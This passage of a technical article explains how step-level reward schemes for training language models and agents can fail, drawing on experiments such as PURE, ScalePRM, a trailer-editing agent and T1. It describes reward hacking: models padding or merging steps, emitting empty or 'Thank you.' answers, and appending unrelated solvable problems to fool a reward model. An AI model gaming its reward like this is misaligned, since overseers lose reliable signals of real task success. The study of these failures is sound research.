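Here T controls how much of the weight goes to the worst step, and Cheng and colleagues set it to 0.1. For three steps with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the worst step gets more than 99.9 per cent of the weight, and the new rewards add up to about 0.1. The program can then sum the rewards as usual. Each step up to the worst one has a return of roughly the worst step's score, and later steps have returns near zero. In the nine-step answer, a milder version with T = 1 gave every step a negative return,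 with the lowest at the first mistake.

With summed rewards, training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to about 30 per cent, below its 39.5 per cent before training. This happened even when a tenth of the problems also had a *verifiable reward*, which was 1 if the final answer matched the known one and 0 otherwise. With the minimum reward instead of the sum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps.

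The table gives the average scores for the minimum method and for verifiable rewards alone.

| Model | Untrained | Step rewards only | Verifiable rewards only | Step rewards plus 10% verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

The combination did best with all three models. It beat step rewards alone by four points with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and by two to three points with the other two models. Nearly all of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain came from one benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60.0 to 82.5 per cent. On the other four benchmarks, the two methods differed by less than a point on average for that model.

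The collapse is strong evidence against using this sum without other safeguards, but it may have more than one cause. In the nine-step example, summed returns ranged from −1.24 to 2.54, while the minimum method's ranged only from −0.32 to −0.05. Larger returns produce larger updates, so the size of the rewards may have contributed to the collapse, along with the incentive to plan without solving.

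Using the minimum also failed when the model was trained on step rewards alone. At about step 270, that run began to get higher rewards from the process reward model while answering fewer problems correctly. The model had learned to write text such as "Thank you." or nothing at all. A process reward model that reads from left to right scores such a step without information about whether a solution will follow. Since an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it, it is hard for a longer answer to score higher than a single harmless step. Cheng and colleagues saw this failure in every run that relied on step rewards alone. The table reports the best saved version of each model, so it does not show the later decline. Checking a tenth of the final answers prevented the failure because an empty answer earned nothing on those problems.

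### Averages that reward longer or shorter answers

Dividing by the number of steps seems a simpler way to stop padding. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, tested several rewards of this kind with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Their process reward model wrote an explanation before marking each step, and then gave a verdict on the whole solution. One reward combined the two kinds of judgement:

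reward = 0.4 × (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 × verdict

The verdict was 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. During training, the model began splitting simple operations into many small steps. A problem it solved in 19 steps early in training took 39 later, with ordinary additions spread over several steps. Training with this reward gave the lowest accuracy of the four methods tested.

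Splitting a solution into more steps may raise its reward only slightly, but that small gain can still affect training. If two failed solutions each have one wrong step, the one with 19 steps earns 0.379 and the one with 39 earns 0.390. The training method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), scores each solution relative to others for the same problem by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the spread. When all the solutions get the same verdict, they differ only in the fraction of correct steps, and dividing by a small spread can turn that difference into a strong training signal.

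Another reward had the opposite effect. It gave each correct step 1/K and each wrong step −1/K, where K was the number of steps in the solution. The model learned to put its whole solution into a single step. Rahman and colleagues explain that a single correct step earned the full reward of 1, while each correct step in a multi-step solution earned only a fraction of it.

The zero point adds to this effect, because the method subtracts the average step reward from every step before summing the rewards from that step to the end of the solution. Suppose 15 solutions have ten correct steps each, and a sixteenth puts everything into one correct step. Each solution's rewards add up to 1, and the average step reward is about 0.106. After the subtraction, a ten-step solution totals −0.06 and the one-step solution 0.89. The subtraction acts as a negative constant offset, so it favours short episodes.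 Cheng and colleagues found the same bias when they subtracted an average for every step, and their model also began to write one very long step.

Rahman and colleagues observed both failures in methods without a penalty on the number of steps. Their main results came from a simpler approach, in which the process reward model checked every step but only its final score counted as reward. This reached an average accuracy of 47.4 per cent on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9 per cent for training on known answers. But without strict rules on answer format, models learned to append an unrelated problem that they could solve, and the reward model approved the whole text. Adding up rewards cannot explain that failure, since the model received only one score.

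A third method used the step judgements without adding them up. It trained on a step only when the judgement of that step agreed with the verdict on the whole solution, so it did not punish a correct step in a poor solution. It scored 44.0 per cent on three of the benchmarks, compared with 41.1 per cent for training on the verdict alone. Without a step penalty, however, it also inflated the number of steps. As solutions grew longer, the reward model detected few of their mistakes, and most steps kept whatever credit the verdict gave them.

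### An editing agent that kept gathering evidence

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained an agent based on Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers. The agent could inspect footage, run editing tools and check its work before delivering a result. They trained it on 716 tasks from 43 films and tested it on 81 tasks from six other films. In the longest tasks, called Fine Cut, it had to add sound and transitions to a rough edit.

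Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash model scored each of the agent's turns, which might include one or more tool calls. The researchers scored the final result separately, using fixed rules, a different Gemini model or both, depending on the task. In one version, they gave the turn rewards a fixed weight of 0.5. In another, they kept that weight for the first 20 of 50 training updates, reduced it to zero by update 30, and then trained on the final result alone.

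| Training reward | Turns | Tool calls | Runs cut off | Overall score | Fine Cut score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result only | 45.1 | 52.2 | 0.3% | 0.413 | 0.201 |
| Result plus fixed turn rewards | 82.4 | 165.8 | 44.1% | 0.334 | 0.239 |
| Result plus fading turn rewards | 56.9 | 99.5 | 6.2% | 0.447 | 0.293 |

With fixed turn rewards, the agent kept calling tools to gather evidence and often reached its limit before committing to a result. After update 30, its turn rewards kept rising while the quality of its results fell. Gradually removing the turn rewards preserved much of the extra inspection and reduced the share of runs cut off to 6.2 per cent.

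This behaviour resembles that of the robot that circles near its goal, but the training method compared each turn's score with those of other runs at the same turn and credited the difference to that turn alone. Because it did not add up rewards over the rest of a run, an extra turn could not increase the credit for earlier ones. Mostly positive scores could not directly favour long runs either, because the comparison subtracted their average.

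Zhao and colleagues suggest that the turn rewards encouraged useful habits, such as inspecting footage and reflecting on mistakes, but that the agent later overused them and ran out of turns before finishing. The judge may also have scored another careful inspection above delivering the result, in which case a myopic agent would keep inspecting. A method that only stops rewards from accumulating would not fix this.

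Turn rewards were most useful in Fine Cut. Before training, the judge rated 16.7 per cent of the agent's Fine Cut turns as positive and 35.8 per cent as negative, while in the other three task types it rated far more turns positive than negative. Fine Cut runs contained a more even mixture of good and bad turns, so one score for the whole run did little to show which turns to repeat. In the shorter tasks, training on the result alone did about as well as fading turn rewards.

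The researchers chose when to fade out the rewards after seeing the fixed-weight run go wrong, so a developer with a new task would have to make a similar test run or guess. The researchers also repeated the evaluation four times, but this does not show how much the results would vary between training runs.

### Longer runs for a score paid once

An agent can take more turns even when it receives all its reward at the end. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model to carry out programming and administration tasks through the command line. Each task had a set of automatic tests, and the reward was the number of tests passed divided by 20. They call this a dense process reward because it gives credit for partial success, but the agent received it only once, after its last action. They set γ to 1.

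Under this reward, a turn carries no bonus or penalty of its own. An agent that has passed seven tests gains from continuing if it might pass an eighth without breaking the others. The number of tests limits the total reward, since passing the same test twice earns nothing more. Tasks have a median of four tests and a maximum of about 35. Once every test passes, the agent cannot keep collecting reward as it could in a positive circuit.

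In earlier experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model, Yang and colleagues saw the number of turns grow uncontrollably. They tried several ways of adjusting the reward for length, but with one of them, an additive length penalty, runs still grew beyond 50 turns without levelling off. They trained the 122-billion-parameter model without length adjustments and monitored its runs instead. The average run grew from 10.4 turns to about 21, levelling off after about 60 training steps.

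Much of this growth appears to have been useful. The model solved 49.4 per cent of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks not in the training data, before reinforcement learning and 64.0 per cent afterwards. But in one evaluation, its average number of turns rose from 31.5 to 94.4. On six tasks that it failed, the trained model used between 164 and 473 turns before running out of time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used between 6 and 40. The two models had different input and output limits and reasoning settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training. It does show that a model can continue long after more turns stop helping, even with no reward for each step.

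### Comparing the remedies

Scoring an answer by its lowest step score is the most direct defence against padding when steps are easy to separate and one error can ruin the answer, as in mathematics. It suits open-ended work less well, because an agent that recovers from an early mistake still receives the score of its worst step. It also needs a check on the final answer, or the safest answer may be one that attempts nothing. Averaging the step scores protects less well against padding, since a model can dilute its mistakes with easy steps. A method that subtracts an average at each step can favour answers with too few steps.

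A developer could reward the change in the estimated chance of success at each step, instead of rewarding each correct step. Let pₜ be the estimated probability, after step t, that the final answer will be correct. Apart from how it treats the end of an answer, this is potential-based shaping with pₜ as the potential, so at γ = 1 the rewards over T steps add up to p_T − p₀. If the estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the total is 0.4 regardless of the number of steps. A padded step that leaves the estimate unchanged earns nothing. However, if the final reward is based on the estimate p_T, a model can gain by writing something that merely looks likely to succeed. The developer can prevent this by replacing p_T with the actual result, 1 or 0. The total is then the result minus p₀, so the best answer is the same as with a single score, but the model gets earlier information about which steps helped.

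The model has to lose reward when the estimate falls, as well as gain it when the estimate rises. Otherwise it could earn reward repeatedly by making and correcting the same error, as the bicycle agent did by riding in circles.

A developer could also shift the step rewards so that a correct step earns 0 and a wrong one loses reward. Subtracting 0.9 in the earlier example leaves rewards of 0 and −0.8. Correct padding then earns nothing, as it would if the rewards were optimal advantages. But if the model makes mistakes in a tenth of its steps, each extra step lowers the total reward by 0.08 on average, so the model may skip necessary work unless the reward for a correct final answer outweighs that loss.

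Discounting reduces the gain from padding without removing its cause. With a reward of 0.9 for every correct step and γ = 0.9 per step, five steps have a return of 3.7 and 20 have a return of 7.9. If a correct final answer adds 1 to the last step's reward, then by the threshold from the circling example, padding stops increasing the return only when γ falls below about 0.53. With γ that low, a reward ten steps ahead keeps less than 0.2 per cent of its weight, so the final answer would have almost no influence on the model's first steps.

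The discount factor γ in language-model training also usually applies to each token. In PURE, a step's reward arrives on its last token. If steps have 60 tokens, a discount factor of 0.99 per token amounts to about 0.55 per step. A model could then gain by writing shorter steps, because their rewards would arrive sooner. Cheng and colleagues derive the minimum method with γ = 1, and Yang and colleagues also train with γ = 1, which avoids this dependence on step length.

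A developer can fade out step rewards without assuming anything about how long a step should be or how the scores combine. The developer does need a reliable score for the finished work, because by the end of training the model learns only from that score. Rewards for the change in estimated success can stay throughout training, but only if the estimates are good enough to guide the model and the actual result replaces the final estimate.
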